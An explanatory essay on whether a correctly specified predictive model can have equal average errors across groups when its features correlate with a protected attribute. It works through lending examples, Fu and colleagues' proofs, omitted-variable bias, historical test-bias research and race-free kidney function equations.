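# Whether a correctly specified model can be free of algorithmic bias when its features are correlated with a protected attribute

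## What it means for a predictive model to be biased against a group

Lenders, hospitals, courts and colleges use predictive models, which are formulas that take facts about a person and estimate something nobody can observe yet, such as whether that person will repay a loan or do well in the first year of a degree. Because people act on these estimates, researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether the formulas are biased against particular groups, such as women or Black applicants. *Model Mis-specification and Algorithmic Bias* (Fu, Liang and Zhang, 2021) argued that if a model contains every variable that matters and has the right mathematical form, its average error is the same for each group, however much its features reveal about group membership. This argument qualifies a common suspicion in the field that deleting race or sex from the data achieves little, because address, income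 and schooling may still reveal it and a model built on them may therefore treat the groups unfairly.

Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "error", "bias" and "right form" mean, and a small invented example helps clarify these terms.

### A lender and its errors

Suppose a lender has made 300 loans and wants to predict how much money it will lose on new ones. This loss is the *outcome*, Y. The lender's model predicts Y from a single input, or *feature*, X, which is the applicant's existing debt and equals zero, one or two years' income. The *protected attribute*, A, is membership of a group, such as a race or sex, whose unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. Of the 300 borrowers, 100 belong to the protected group (A = 1) and 200 to the other group (A = 0). The lender does not give A to the model.

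| Debt, in years of income | Protected borrowers | Other borrowers | Average loss, either group | Model's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | $0 | −$333 | −$333 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | $1,000 | $1,667 | +$667 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | $4,000 | $3,667 | −$333 |

The lender's files contain a record of the loss, called the *label*, rather than the loss itself. The record can differ from the actual loss, for instance if staff write off the arrears of one group sooner than those of the other. Some outcomes cannot be measured directly at all, and analysts have to infer them from something observable. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) gives teacher effectiveness and the risk of reoffending as examples. We assume for now that the lender's records are accurate.

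Debt is a *proxy* here, meaning a feature correlated with the protected attribute. Protected borrowers owe 1.2 years' income on average and the others 0.9, so someone who saw only the debts could make a reasonable guess about who is protected. One in ten debt-free borrowers is protected, compared with six in ten of those who owe one year's income. Fairness researchers use the term *redundant encoding* when one can infer the protected attribute from the other features, singly or together, even after deleting it. With many features, the guess can become almost certain.

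A *conditional expectation* is the average of one quantity among cases that share a value of another. E[Y | X = 1], the average loss among borrowers who owe one year's income, is $1,000. E[Y | A = 1], the average loss in the protected group, is $1,800, and E[Y | A = 0] is $1,600. The protected group's average loss is higher only because of how its debts are distributed. At any given level of debt, the average loss is the same in both groups, so E[Y | X, A] = E[Y | X]. Features with this property are *group-sufficient*, meaning that once the lender knows them, also knowing a borrower's group does not change the expected loss.

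The *prediction error* is the prediction minus the outcome, Ŷ − Y, so a positive error is an overprediction. The model in the table predicts an average loss of $2,067 for protected borrowers, which is $267 too much, and $1,467 for the others, which is $133 too little. The *group error gap* is the average error in the protected group minus the average error in the other group:

τ = E[Ŷ − Y | A = 1] − E[Ŷ − Y | A = 0]

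For this lender it comes to $267 + $133 = $400. Fu and colleagues call this quantity algorithmic bias, which is what "bias" means in their claim.

The gap compares the groups' prediction errors, so a model can predict higher losses for the protected group and still have a gap of zero. A model that predicted $1,800 for the protected group and $1,600 for the other would have no gap, because those are the true averages. An auditor who compared total predicted losses with total actual losses would miss the lender's gap, because the lender overpredicts by $267 a hundred times and underpredicts by $133 two hundred times, and these errors cancel apart from rounding.

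Whether a positive gap hurts the protected group depends on what the model predicts. Overpredicting borrowers' losses leads to undeserved refusals and high interest rates, whereas overpredicting their creditworthiness helps them. Fu and colleagues reverse this in one passage. They define the error as prediction minus outcome, but then read a positive τ for creditworthiness as bias against the protected group, when by their own definition it means the model overpredicts that group's creditworthiness relative to the other group's. This mistake affects how to interpret the signs of their results, but not whether the gap is zero.

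### A wrong and a right model of the same relation

The lender's model is a straight line: predicted loss = −$333 + $2,000 × debt. Of all straight lines, it has the smallest average squared error on the 300 loans, which is the usual criterion for fitting one (least squares). But the losses rise with the square of the debt, from $0 to $1,000 to $4,000, so the line predicts too large a loss in the middle and too small a loss at both ends. For debt-free borrowers, it predicts a $333 profit.

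The $400 arises because 60 of the 100 protected borrowers are in the middle, where the line overpredicts, while 160 of the other 200 are at the ends, where it underpredicts. The shape of the formula is the only cause, since the model did not use group membership, the lender's records contain no mistakes, and the groups behave alike at equal debt.

If the lender adds a squared term, least squares finds the true relation, predicted loss = $1,000 × debt², and the average error falls to zero at every level of debt. The average predictions become $1,800 and $1,600, and the gap in average error between the groups disappears, even though debt still predicts group membership as well as it did before.

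The second model is *correctly specified*, meaning it has the right functional form and all the relevant variables, so that with unlimited data it recovers the true relation between features and outcome. *Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide to discrimination for data scientists, defines a misspecified model as one with the wrong form or the wrong set of features. Its example of a wrong form, as above, is a linear model of a quadratic relation. The features are wrong when there is an *omitted variable*, something that helps to determine the outcome but is missing from the model. If losses also depended on savings and the lender kept no record of savings, no model based on debt alone would be correctly specified.

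### The claim, and the belief it opposes

In a 2021 preprint, Fu, Liang and Zhang claim that a correctly specified model has an average error of zero in the population and in each group, so the group error gap is also zero. They hold that this is true even when the protected group is much smaller than the other or has more unfavourable labels, and even when the features are correlated with group membership.

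That last condition is the contentious one. Fu and colleagues describe the view that redundant encoding is problematic as "a common belief", but an incomplete one. The belief is understandable, because a model without access to race can infer it from other features and might then penalise people for it indirectly. *Conscientious Classification* discusses this case as a form of misspecification, in which the modeller omits the protected attribute but leaves in features correlated with both it and the target.

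In the lender's case, though, reconstructing membership would not improve the model's predictions. Once the formula includes debt in the right way, membership adds no information about the average loss, so the weight on debt reflects only how debt relates to loss. If membership did add information, that conclusion would no longer hold, and much of the disagreement over the claim is about how often this happens.

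Fu and colleagues describe a general view in the literature that algorithms are not biased in themselves but reflect and amplify biases in data, such as prejudiced labels, too few cases from one group, or records of uneven quality. They argue instead that a misspecified model can produce a large gap even when the data are faultless, as the lender's straight-line model did. On their account, features correlated with a protected attribute don't by themselves make a model biased, but the choice of model is a more likely source of bias than many had thought.

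Fu and colleagues limit the claim in two ways. The training data must represent the population accurately, with no sampling bias or labelling errors. The claim also covers only the score a model assigns, not the bank's use of it, such as where it sets the cut-off for a loan. They set these matters aside to separate the model's contribution to an unequal result from that of the data and the people, not because they think them unimportant. They also anticipate the objection that perfectly specified models hardly exist, and answer that the ideal case still helps identify which of these causes is responsible. The next section goes through their short proof.

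### An old measure

Fu and colleagues present the group error gap as a new measure and cite nothing from educational testing, where a very similar idea was more than fifty years old. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace that idea to the years after the United States Civil Rights Act of 1964, when the tests that employers and colleges relied on came under public scrutiny. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, a report for the Educational Testing Service, called a test biased for a subgroup if it led to "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for its members. The prediction is of a criterion, the testing profession's word for the outcome a test is meant to forecast.

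In T. Anne Cleary's procedure, one fits a single regression line for all students to predict college grades from test scores, then checks whether the predictions are consistently too high or too low for one group. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote her to show that she considered the word "unfair" particularly apt when the prediction was too low.

She applied this to the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), the American college admissions test, at three integrated, state-funded colleges. Many colleges at the time kept no usable record of race, so she drew her data on race from an admissions office, a list of Black students from the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs. She then tested whether the relation of SAT scores and high-school rank to college grades differed between Black and white students. At the two eastern colleges, Cleary found no significant difference between the regression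 lines. At the third, in the southwest, the lines differed, and the common line overpredicted the grades of Black students, the opposite of what critics of the test might have expected. By her definition, the SAT was slightly biased in favour of Black students at that college. Cleary's 1968 journal article, also titled *Test Bias*, brought the work to a wider readership.

Three colleges are weak evidence about a national test, but larger studies later found overprediction as well. Hutchinson and Mitchell caution that the SAT may be biased and college grades even more so. Prediction errors are less reliable evidence of bias when the outcome they are measured against is itself biased.

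Cleary's criterion considers each group separately, whereas the group error gap is the difference between two groups' average errors. A model that overpredicted by $200 for everybody would therefore be biased for both groups in Cleary's sense but have no gap. This distinction disappears when the errors cancel over the whole population, as they do for the lender's line, because one group's average error can then be above zero only if the other's is below it. Cleary's procedure is also stricter, because it requires the common line to fit both groups. A line could overpredict for a group's high scorers and underpredict for its low scorers, yet have an average error of zero for that group. The earlier criterion closest to the gap is probably the one Jones called "mean fair" in 1973, which requires only that a group's average prediction equal its average outcome. Hutchinson and Mitchell, who matched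 the old criteria to those of machine learning two years before Fu and colleagues wrote, found no modern counterpart for it.

Testing researchers have continued to use the idea, which they call differential prediction. Dorans (2013), in *ETS Contributions to the Quantitative Assessment of Item, Test, and Score Fairness*, reviews the procedures that the Educational Testing Service has developed for it over several decades. According to Mbekeani and Koretz, in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, studies find that Black and Hispanic students on average earn lower first-year grades than their admissions tests predict. Researchers still disagree about why. Mbekeani and Koretz suggest that part of the reason may be that these students attended high schools whose graduates do worse than predicted whatever their race. If so, some of the test's apparent bias for or against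 a group is the effect of a variable that the prediction left out.

### Other things people mean by "biased"

Fu and colleagues' claim concerns only average errors, but critics who call a model biased often mean something else. Some mean that its *error rates* differ, for example because it rejects a larger share of the people who would have repaid in one group than in the other. Equal average errors do not rule this out, as a later section explains. Others compare *selection rates*, the share of each group that gets the loan. If the lender adopted the correct curve and refused everyone with a predicted loss above $500, it would refuse 90 per cent of protected applicants like those in the table and 55 per cent of the others, even though the group error gap would be zero. Still others object to *use of the attribute* and call a model biased if it takes race or sex as an input, regardless of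 its predictions. By that definition the lender's straight line was not biased, because group membership was not an input, even though it overcharged the protected group.

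## The proof that a correctly specified model errs equally for both groups on average

Fu and colleagues prove their result first for a linear model of a numerical outcome and then for a probit model of a yes-or-no event. Both proofs take only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions.

### The linear case

Suppose that two features determine the outcome, apart from some noise:

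Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + ε

The noise, ε, is whatever the features don't explain. Fu and colleagues assume that it averages zero at every combination of feature values, E[ε | X] = 0, and also within each group, E[ε | A = 1] = E[ε | A = 0] = 0.

The model has the right form, Ŷ = c₀ + c₁X₁ + c₂X₂, and least squares chooses the coefficients c that make the average squared error over the whole population as small as possible. Write X for the list (1, X₁, X₂), where the 1 goes with the constant term. At the minimum the errors cannot be correlated with any feature, since otherwise a small change to that feature's coefficient would reduce them. This condition gives

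c = E[XXᵀ]⁻¹ E[XY]

Substituting the formula for Y into E[XY] gives E[XXᵀ]b + E[Xε]. The second term is zero because the noise averages zero whatever the features are. In the first term, E[XXᵀ] cancels with its inverse, leaving c = b, so least squares recovers the true coefficients. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assumption Lean Regression* that the least-squares solution exists as long as the variances are finite and no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. The data need not be normally distributed, and the noise can be larger for some people than for others.

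With the true coefficients in place, the prediction error is

Ŷ − Y = −ε

The model's average error in the population is zero. In group a, the average error is −E[ε | A = a], which is zero by the second assumption, so τ = 0. The proof doesn't use the relation between the features and A, so the result holds however strongly X₁ and X₂ are correlated with group membership.

### The probit case

For an event such as a default, let Z be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A probit model turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability with the function Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. Fu and colleagues take the outcome Y to be a person's true risk, the probability that Z = 1:

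Y = Φ(b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂)

A lender's files show who defaulted but not anyone's risk. A probit model fitted to enough records of Z still recovers the true coefficients, so its predicted risk is Φ of the same sum. The error is then zero for every person, and therefore for every group. The same is true of the logit model, which uses a slightly different S-shaped curve.

This looks stronger than the linear result because it compares the prediction with the borrower's risk of default rather than with whether the borrower defaults. For a borrower with a 20 per cent risk, even a perfect prediction is 80 points too low if they default and 20 points too high if they don't. Comparing the prediction with the risk removes that noise. Fu and colleagues also define the risk as a function of the features alone, so group membership can affect it only through those features. An auditor, who sees only defaults,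 would have to assume separately that people with the same features default equally often in both groups.

### Where group size and base rates could have entered

Group size could affect the result through the fitting. If a share p of the population is protected, least squares minimises

p × (mean squared error in the protected group) + (1 − p) × (mean squared error in the other group)

When the model's functional form is right and the features are group-sufficient, the true coefficients minimise both groups' terms in the loss at once, so the weight on each term makes no difference. A model with the wrong form usually has no single set of coefficients that is best for both groups, and the solution is a compromise that favours the larger one.

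Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) use this property as a definition in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, where a regression is well specified when its coefficients do not depend on how the features are distributed. Weighting people differently based on their features therefore leaves a well-specified fit unchanged. Berk and colleagues also describe what happens when a model is misspecified. Suppose income depends on education through the same curve for men and women, but an analyst fits a straight line to each group. If men and women have different amounts of education, the two lines will have different slopes, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that education affects income differently for men and women.

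*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a related theorem about models trained on one population and used on another with a different mix of features. If the model is well specified, ordinary maximum likelihood on the first population's data does as well as any method could, up to a constant factor. Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit logit and probit models, and with normal noise it amounts to least squares. A lender with the right model and group-sufficient features would therefore not need to give the protected group's records extra weight to make up for their small number. The paper also shows that maximum likelihood loses this guarantee when the model is misspecified, and that reweighting can then work better.

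The protected group may well have a higher base rate of default, and the correct model then predicts more defaults for it. But this works only if the features account for the whole difference in default rates. Suppose a medical test detects 90 per cent of cases and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy people, in both groups. If a tenth of one group has the disease and half of the other, a positive result means a 50 per cent risk in the first group and a 90 per cent risk in the second. No single prediction for a positive result is therefore right for both groups.

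Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call this situation label shift. It is one of six ways they let groups differ, not counting biased selection into the data. The features are group-sufficient in only one of the six, covariate shift, where the distribution of features differs between groups but the relation between features and outcome is the same, as Fu and colleagues assume.

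### The simulated data

Fu and colleagues checked the result on simulated data with 10,000 people in each group. They set the intercept to −2 and the coefficients of both features to 1. X₁ averages 1 in both groups, while X₂ averages 3 in the protected group and 1 in the other group. The average outcome is therefore −2 + 1 + 3 = 2 for the protected group and −2 + 1 + 1 = 0 for the other group. Within each group, both features and the noise have a variance of 1.

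Group membership can be predicted fairly well from these features. Someone who guessed "protected" whenever X₂ was above 2 would be right 84 per cent of the time. The base rates also differ widely. In the probit version, which applies Φ to the same weighted sum, the stated settings imply an average risk of about 92 per cent in the protected group and 50 per cent in the other.

For models of the right form with both features, the paper reports these average errors, rounded here to four decimals:

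| Data and model | Other group | Protected group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0023 |
| Logit | 0.0003 | −0.0011 | −0.0013 |
| Probit | −0.0008 | 0.0012 | 0.0020 |

The linear gap of 0.0023 is tiny compared with the difference of 2 between the groups' average outcomes. With samples of this size, noise alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.01, so the result is compatible with a true gap of zero. The logit and probit gaps, which are differences in probability, are at most 0.2 percentage points.

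Because the groups are equal in size, the simulation does not test the claim about small groups. One can work out what would happen, though, if 18,000 people belonged to the other group and only 2,000 to the protected group:

| | 10,000 and 10,000 | 18,000 other and 2,000 protected |
|---|---|---|
| Average of X₂ | 2 | 1.2 |
| Variance of X₂ | 2 | 1.36 |
| Covariance of X₁ and X₂ | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average outcome | 1 | 0.2 |
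| Least-squares coefficients | −2, 1, 1 | −2, 1, 1 |
| Expected gap | 0 | 0 |
| Typical chance gap, true coefficients | 0.014 | 0.024 |

The least-squares formula gives the same coefficients even though all its inputs change. The expected gap in error between the groups stays at zero, and only the random variation around it grows.

The paper's table reports outcomes minus predictions rather than predictions minus outcomes, the same reversal as in the passage on creditworthiness. When Fu and colleagues leave X₂ out of the linear model, the best remaining prediction averages 1 in both groups, because X₁ has the same mean in both and is uncorrelated with X₂ in the pooled data. Prediction minus outcome is then +1 for the other group and −1 for the protected group. The gap is −2, which is also the result of the paper's own formula for an omitted variable. The table lists these three figures as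 −1.01, +1.01 and +2.02, respectively.

The paper also makes two smaller sign errors. The corollary that states τ = 0 drops the minus sign from −ε, and in the logit row the two group errors average −0.0004, but the paper lists the population error as +0.0004. A reader who trusted the signs in the table would conclude that the model without X₂ overpredicts for the protected group, when it underpredicts.

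### Noise that cancels overall but not within each group

The weakest point of the linear proof is its second assumption, that the noise averages zero in each group. Once least squares has found the true coefficients, the gap is only the difference between the two groups' average noise, with the sign reversed. The proof therefore in effect assumes the part that concerns groups, and Fu and colleagues themselves write that the corollary "follows directly from assumptions".

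The first assumption, that the noise averages zero at every combination of features, does not guarantee that it averages zero within each group. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) provides a model that helps explain why. In that model, the outcome depends on the features and on a separate term for group membership, and the features are distributed differently in the two groups. If a modeller leaves out the group term, its effect ends up partly in the predictions and partly in the noise.

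Return to the lender with 300 loans, and suppose now that protected borrowers lose $500 more than others with the same debt, for some reason that debt does not capture:

| Debt, in years of income | Average loss, protected | Average loss, other | Best prediction from debt | Error, protected | Error, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $0 | $50 | −$450 | +$50 |
| 1 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $1,300 | −$200 | +$300 |
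| 2 | $4,500 | $4,000 | $4,150 | −$350 | +$150 |

A curve with a squared term passes through all three best predictions, so the model's form is correct. At every level of debt, the two groups' errors cancel each other, so E[ε | X] = 0 holds. Among those who owe one year's income, for example, the model is $200 too low for 60 protected borrowers and $300 too high for 40 others. But the errors do not cancel within each group, and the average error is −$270 for the protected group and +$135 for the other, a gap of −$405.

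The same calculation works for any model that predicts the average outcome given the features, f(X) = E[Y | X], whether or not it is linear. One can find a group's average outcome by first averaging among its members with the same features and then averaging over the features its members have. Probability theorists call this the tower rule. Subtracting the result from the group's average prediction gives

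E[f(X) − Y | A = a] = E[ E[Y | X] − E[Y | X, A = a] | A = a ]

A group's average error is the average, over its members, of the difference between the average outcome for everyone with a member's features and the average outcome for people in the group with those features. For the protected borrowers, this is (10 × −$450 + 60 × −$200 + 30 × −$350) / 100 = −$270.

The difference is zero for everyone only if the features are group-sufficient. Without group-sufficiency, it can still average out to zero by coincidence, if the model's predictions are too high for protected borrowers with small debts and too low for those with large ones. Fu and colleagues' second assumption permits this, so it is strictly weaker than group-sufficiency. But if the average is zero only because these errors cancel, the gap would reappear as soon as the group's mix of debts changed, so the result is dependable only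 under group-sufficiency.

Actuaries arrived at the same condition separately. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, start from the fact that a price based on the features alone is a weighted average of group-specific prices:

E[Y | X] = E[Y | X, A = 1] × P(A = 1 | X) + E[Y | X, A = 0] × P(A = 0 | X)

The weights are the probabilities of belonging to each group given the features, which is how a model can "infer" a protected attribute it was not given. If the two group-specific prices are equal, however, the weights do not affect the price. Lindholm and colleagues construct an example with two features whose correlations with the protected characteristic are 0.1 and 0.9, and in which the best price is the same with or without that characteristic. This example alone is a weak test, because the feature with the correlation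 of 0.9 affects only how much claims vary, so it drops out of the price. In Fu and colleagues' simulation, the feature that reveals group membership does enter the prediction, with a coefficient of 1, and the gap is still zero. Lindholm and colleagues concede that their example is unrealistic, but note that the argument holds for any dependence between the features and the characteristic.

Computer scientists call a model *multiaccurate* if its average error is close to zero in every group on a chosen list, which can include groups that the features do not determine. The usual formula, which Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) use in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, multiplies a group's average error by its share of the population. An error of 20 percentage points in a group that makes up a tenth of the population therefore counts as 2 percentage points, whereas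 the group error gap includes the full 20.

### The assumptions together

The claim that a correctly specified model has no group error gap depends on five conditions:

- The features are group-sufficient. If they leave out something that affects the outcome and differs between the groups, a gap generally opens up.
- The model has the right functional form, unlike the straight line that the lender first drew through its curved losses.
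- The data are unlimited. With finite data the coefficients are slightly off, and *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that the same estimation error can cost one group more than the other.
- The labels are accurate and the sample represents the population. A model that is correct for distorted records will be wrong about the people.
- The measure applies to the scores and not to the decisions based on them.

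The first three correspond to a decomposition in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018). The paper compares a model's average squared error with that of E[Y | X, A], the best possible prediction from the features and group membership together, and divides the excess error into three parts. One comes from having too little data to find the best model of the chosen type, and another from that type being too simple to match E[Y | X]. The last is the average variance of E[Y | X, A] among people with the same features, which is zero when the features are group-sufficient.

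For yes-or-no outcomes, Liu and colleagues also bound a group's calibration error, which in turn limits its average error. The bound is twice the square root of the ratio of the excess to the group's share of the population, so the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, an excess of only 0.0001 still allows an average error of about six percentage points.

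### If no model is ever correctly specified

One objection is that real models never meet these conditions, and many statisticians would agree. Buja and colleagues call well-specification an ideal and write that "real are only degrees of misspecification". Fu and colleagues reply that the ideal case still helps to identify the cause of an unequal result.

The decomposition suggests how an auditor could find the cause when a lender's model overpredicts one group's losses. If a more flexible formula removes the error, the original formula was wrong. If more records remove it, the sample was too small. If neither helps but predictions improve once the model includes group membership, the features were not group-sufficient. And if the error appears only when the auditor compares predictions with independently verified losses, the lender's records may be wrong. Without the theorem, the auditor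 might stop after finding that debt is correlated with race. I think this is a reasonable defence of the result as a diagnostic tool, though it doesn't show how close real models come to the ideal.

A model's functional form may come fairly close to the correct one. Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models have so many parameters that they are "approximately" well specified. Fu and colleagues' simulation also supports this. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and assumes no particular formula, had a gap of only 0.0012 on the linear data when it had both features. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the linear model's average error in the same table is zero to thirteen decimal places. This suggests that they measured errors on the data used for fitting, where a random forest does especially well. Even a flexible model would still lack any relevant variable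 that nobody recorded.

Whether features are close to group-sufficient has to be checked case by case. Liu and colleagues checked this on Adult, a public dataset of 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict from 14 demographic features whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They fitted the model with and without the group variable and compared the predicted and actual shares of high earners by sex and by race. Leaving out the group variable made the scores only slightly less well calibrated, and the groups' 95 per cent confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. Overlapping intervals can hide modest differences, but on this dataset the other features already contained most of the information that group membership could have added.

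## What happens when a variable that differs between the groups is missing

In the Adult data, the recorded features covered most of the information that group membership could have added, but in other datasets they don't. If a model lacks a variable that affects the outcome and is higher on average in one group, its predictions will usually be too high for one group and too low for the other, even if its formula is the best possible one for the recorded features.

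### The size of the gap

Take the outcome from the linear proof, Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + ε, and suppose nobody recorded X₂. Least squares then fits a straight line in X₁ alone. The line still picks up whatever X₁ reveals about X₂. The best straight-line guess at X₂ is

guess = E[X₂] + k(X₁ − E[X₁]), where k = Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

and the fitted model amounts to the true formula with this guess in place of X₂. Its slope on X₁ is b₁ + b₂k instead of b₁, a distortion that econometricians call omitted-variable bias. Its error is

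Ŷ − Y = b₂(guess − X₂) − ε

Averaging within a group removes the noise, by the proof's second assumption. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the formula that Fu and colleagues derive:

τ = b₂ × (k × D₁ − D₂)

D₁ is the protected group's average X₁ minus the other group's, and D₂ is the same difference for X₂. So k × D₁ is the difference in X₂ one would expect from X₁ alone, and D₂ is the actual difference.

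Suppose a second lender's losses rise linearly with debt, and also by $400 for every month a borrower has been out of work. The lender doesn't record time out of work, and protected borrowers have been out of work two months longer on average. If debt and unemployment are unrelated, k is zero and the gap is $400 × (0 − 2) = −$800, so the model underpredicts the protected group's losses relative to the other's. Now suppose k is 3, meaning that each extra year's income of debt goes with three more months out of work, and that protected borrowers owe 0.3 years' income more on average. The difference in debt then predicts 0.9 of the two months, and the gap shrinks to $400 × (0.9 − 2) = −$440. Debt is correlated with group membership, yet including it makes the gap smaller. If k were 10, the model would overpredict the protected group's relative losses, and the gap would be +$400.

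The gap disappears if the missing variable has no effect, or if k × D₁ equals D₂. Fu and colleagues overlook the second possibility in one proposition, where they state that each group's average error is nonzero unless both features have the same average in the two groups. Their next proposition gives the correct condition.

### Why the overall average doesn't reveal it

The model's constant term makes the average error zero over the whole population. If a share p of the population is protected, then

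p × (average error, protected) + (1 − p) × (average error, other) = 0

The protected group's average error is therefore (1 − p)τ and the other group's is −pτ. The size of each group's error is the size of the gap multiplied by the other group's share of the population, so the smaller group has the larger error.

In the simulated data, D₁ is 0 and D₂ is 2, which makes the gap −2 at any mix of the groups:

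| | 10,000 and 10,000 | 18,000 other and 2,000 protected |
|---|---|---|
| Best prediction from X₁ | X₁ | −1.2 + 1.4X₁ |
| Average error, other group | +1 | +0.2 |
| Average error, protected group | −1 | −1.8 |
| Average error, everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Gap | −2 | −2 |

An auditor who checked only the overall average would miss this gap, just as they would miss the first lender's. For a given gap, the larger of the two groups' errors is smallest when the groups are the same size. If the protected group is outnumbered nine to one, its error is nearly twice what it would be with equal sizes. Fu and colleagues nevertheless call equal sizes the worst case, because both groups then have errors of the same magnitude.

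Their simulations without X₂ gave the following average errors, with the paper's reversed signs corrected:

| Data and model, X₁ only | Other group | Protected group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +1.01 | −1.01 | −2.02 |
| Logit | +0.179 | −0.178 | −0.358 |
| Probit | +0.226 | −0.223 | −0.449 |
| Linear data, random forest | +0.491 | −0.491 | −0.982 |

The logit and probit gaps are 36 and 45 percentage points of risk, somewhat larger than the 34 and 42 points that the stated settings imply. In the paper's table, the row for a curved outcome has the same figures without X₂ as the linear row, ±1.01. The stated settings imply a gap of 9 for the curved outcome, so the repeated figures are probably a copying error.

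The formal proof for the probit case also has a flaw. Fu and colleagues assume that X₂ has the same variance within each group as in the whole population. That is possible only if the groups have the same average X₂, since any difference between their averages would add to the overall variance. Strictly, then, the proof covers only cases where the averages are equal. The conclusion still holds, because the general identity in the previous section doesn't depend on this assumption.

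The random forest's gap is only half of what it should be. X₁ has the same distribution in both groups, so any model that uses X₁ alone must give both groups the same average prediction on new data, and the gap must be the full −2. Fu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is probably another sign that they scored their models on the training data. A deep decision tree nearly repeats the outcome of each person it was fitted to, and that outcome already includes the effect of X₂. The logit results also suggest this, because the paper lists exactly the same overall error for the logit models with and without X₂. On its own training data, a logit model's average predicted risk always equals the observed share of events, whatever features it has. An auditor who tests a flexible model on its training data could miss half of a gap or more.

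### Two meanings of "correctly specified"

Fu and colleagues call the model with X₁ alone misspecified, but many statisticians would call it well specified. When the simulated groups are equal in size, the average outcome among people with a given X₁ is X₁, and the fitted line predicts that average, so no other formula using X₁ alone could do better. Yet the model predicts 1 for everyone with an X₁ of 1, while the average outcome among these people is 2 in the protected group and 0 in the other.

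Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) name this distinction in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*. A *population-optimal* model recovers E[Y | X], the average outcome for everyone with the same features. A *subgroup-optimal* model recovers E[Y | X, A], the average for people with the same features in the same group. The two models give the same predictions when the features are group-sufficient.

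They use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to show when that happens. In one diagram, group membership is linked to the features and the features affect the outcome, but no other path leads from group to outcome. The population-optimal model is then also optimal for each group. Another diagram adds a two-headed arrow between group and outcome. This arrow stands for an unrecorded factor, like the months out of work, that is distributed differently in the groups and affects the outcome other than through the features. The population-optimal model will then generally be wrong for at least one group.

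In the second case, even a very large neural network trained on unlimited data would only recover E[Y | X], so without X₂ it would have the same gap of −2 as the straight line. As remedies, Mhasawade and colleagues describe giving the model group membership as an input or fitting a separate model for each group. The modeller could also find and record the missing variable, which would make the features group-sufficient.

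A subgroup-optimal model must be calibrated in every group, but calibration alone does not make a model subgroup-optimal. For example, a lender who used each group's average loss as the prediction for every member would be right on average in both groups while ignoring everything else about the borrowers.

### Kidney function with and without race

The best evidence on how much a missing variable matters comes from medicine, where researchers have compared the same models with and without race. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly means giving the patient a tracer and timing how quickly it clears, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product whose level in the blood also depends on muscle mass. Earlier studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than others with the same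 measured GFR. Creatinine, age and sex are therefore not group-sufficient, and the standard American equation of 2009 included a term for Black race.

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared this equation with two race-free versions. For one they simply dropped the race term, which gave Black patients the estimate for everyone else. For the other they refitted the whole equation without race on the original development data, 8,254 people of whom 31.5 per cent were Black. They then tested all of them on 4,050 people from 12 other studies, including 579 Black participants. The table gives the median of estimated minus measured GFR, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface:

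| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With race term | +3.7 | +0.5 | +3.2 |
| Race term dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 | −7.6 |
| Refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | −7.6 |

Refitting changed how the error was divided between the groups but not the gap between them, much as changing the mix of groups did in the simulated data. Inker and colleagues confirmed this by reweighting the development data so that the share of Black participants ranged from 0% to 100%. Each group's error changed, but the difference between the groups stayed the same.

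The equation with a race term had no bias in either group on the development data, but on the new data it overestimated Black participants' kidney function. When Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, this error disappeared, but the equation then underestimated the other participants' kidney function, and the gap of 3.2 between the groups' errors remained. A race term corrects for the average difference between groups in the data used to fit it, and that difference may not be the same in other data.

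Measuring cystatin C worked better than either approach. The kidneys filter this protein as well as creatinine, but its level depends less on muscle mass. An equation that used cystatin C without race had almost no bias in either group. An equation that used both markers without race had a smaller gap between the groups than the race-free creatinine equations. It was also more accurate for individuals, with over 90 per cent of estimates within 30 per cent of the measured value.

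Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, pooled the available studies, six of which compared Black and other participants. With cystatin C alone, the average error was +0.5 for Black participants and −0.1 for the others, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. With creatinine, the errors were −2.1 and −1.3. The pooled creatinine figure mixes equations with and without a race term, whose errors for Black participants tend to point in opposite directions, so they partly cancel. Individual results for Black participants ranged from an overestimate of 9.0 to an underestimate of 12.3. We can therefore learn little from the pooled average about the gap in individual creatinine equations or the effect of the race term.

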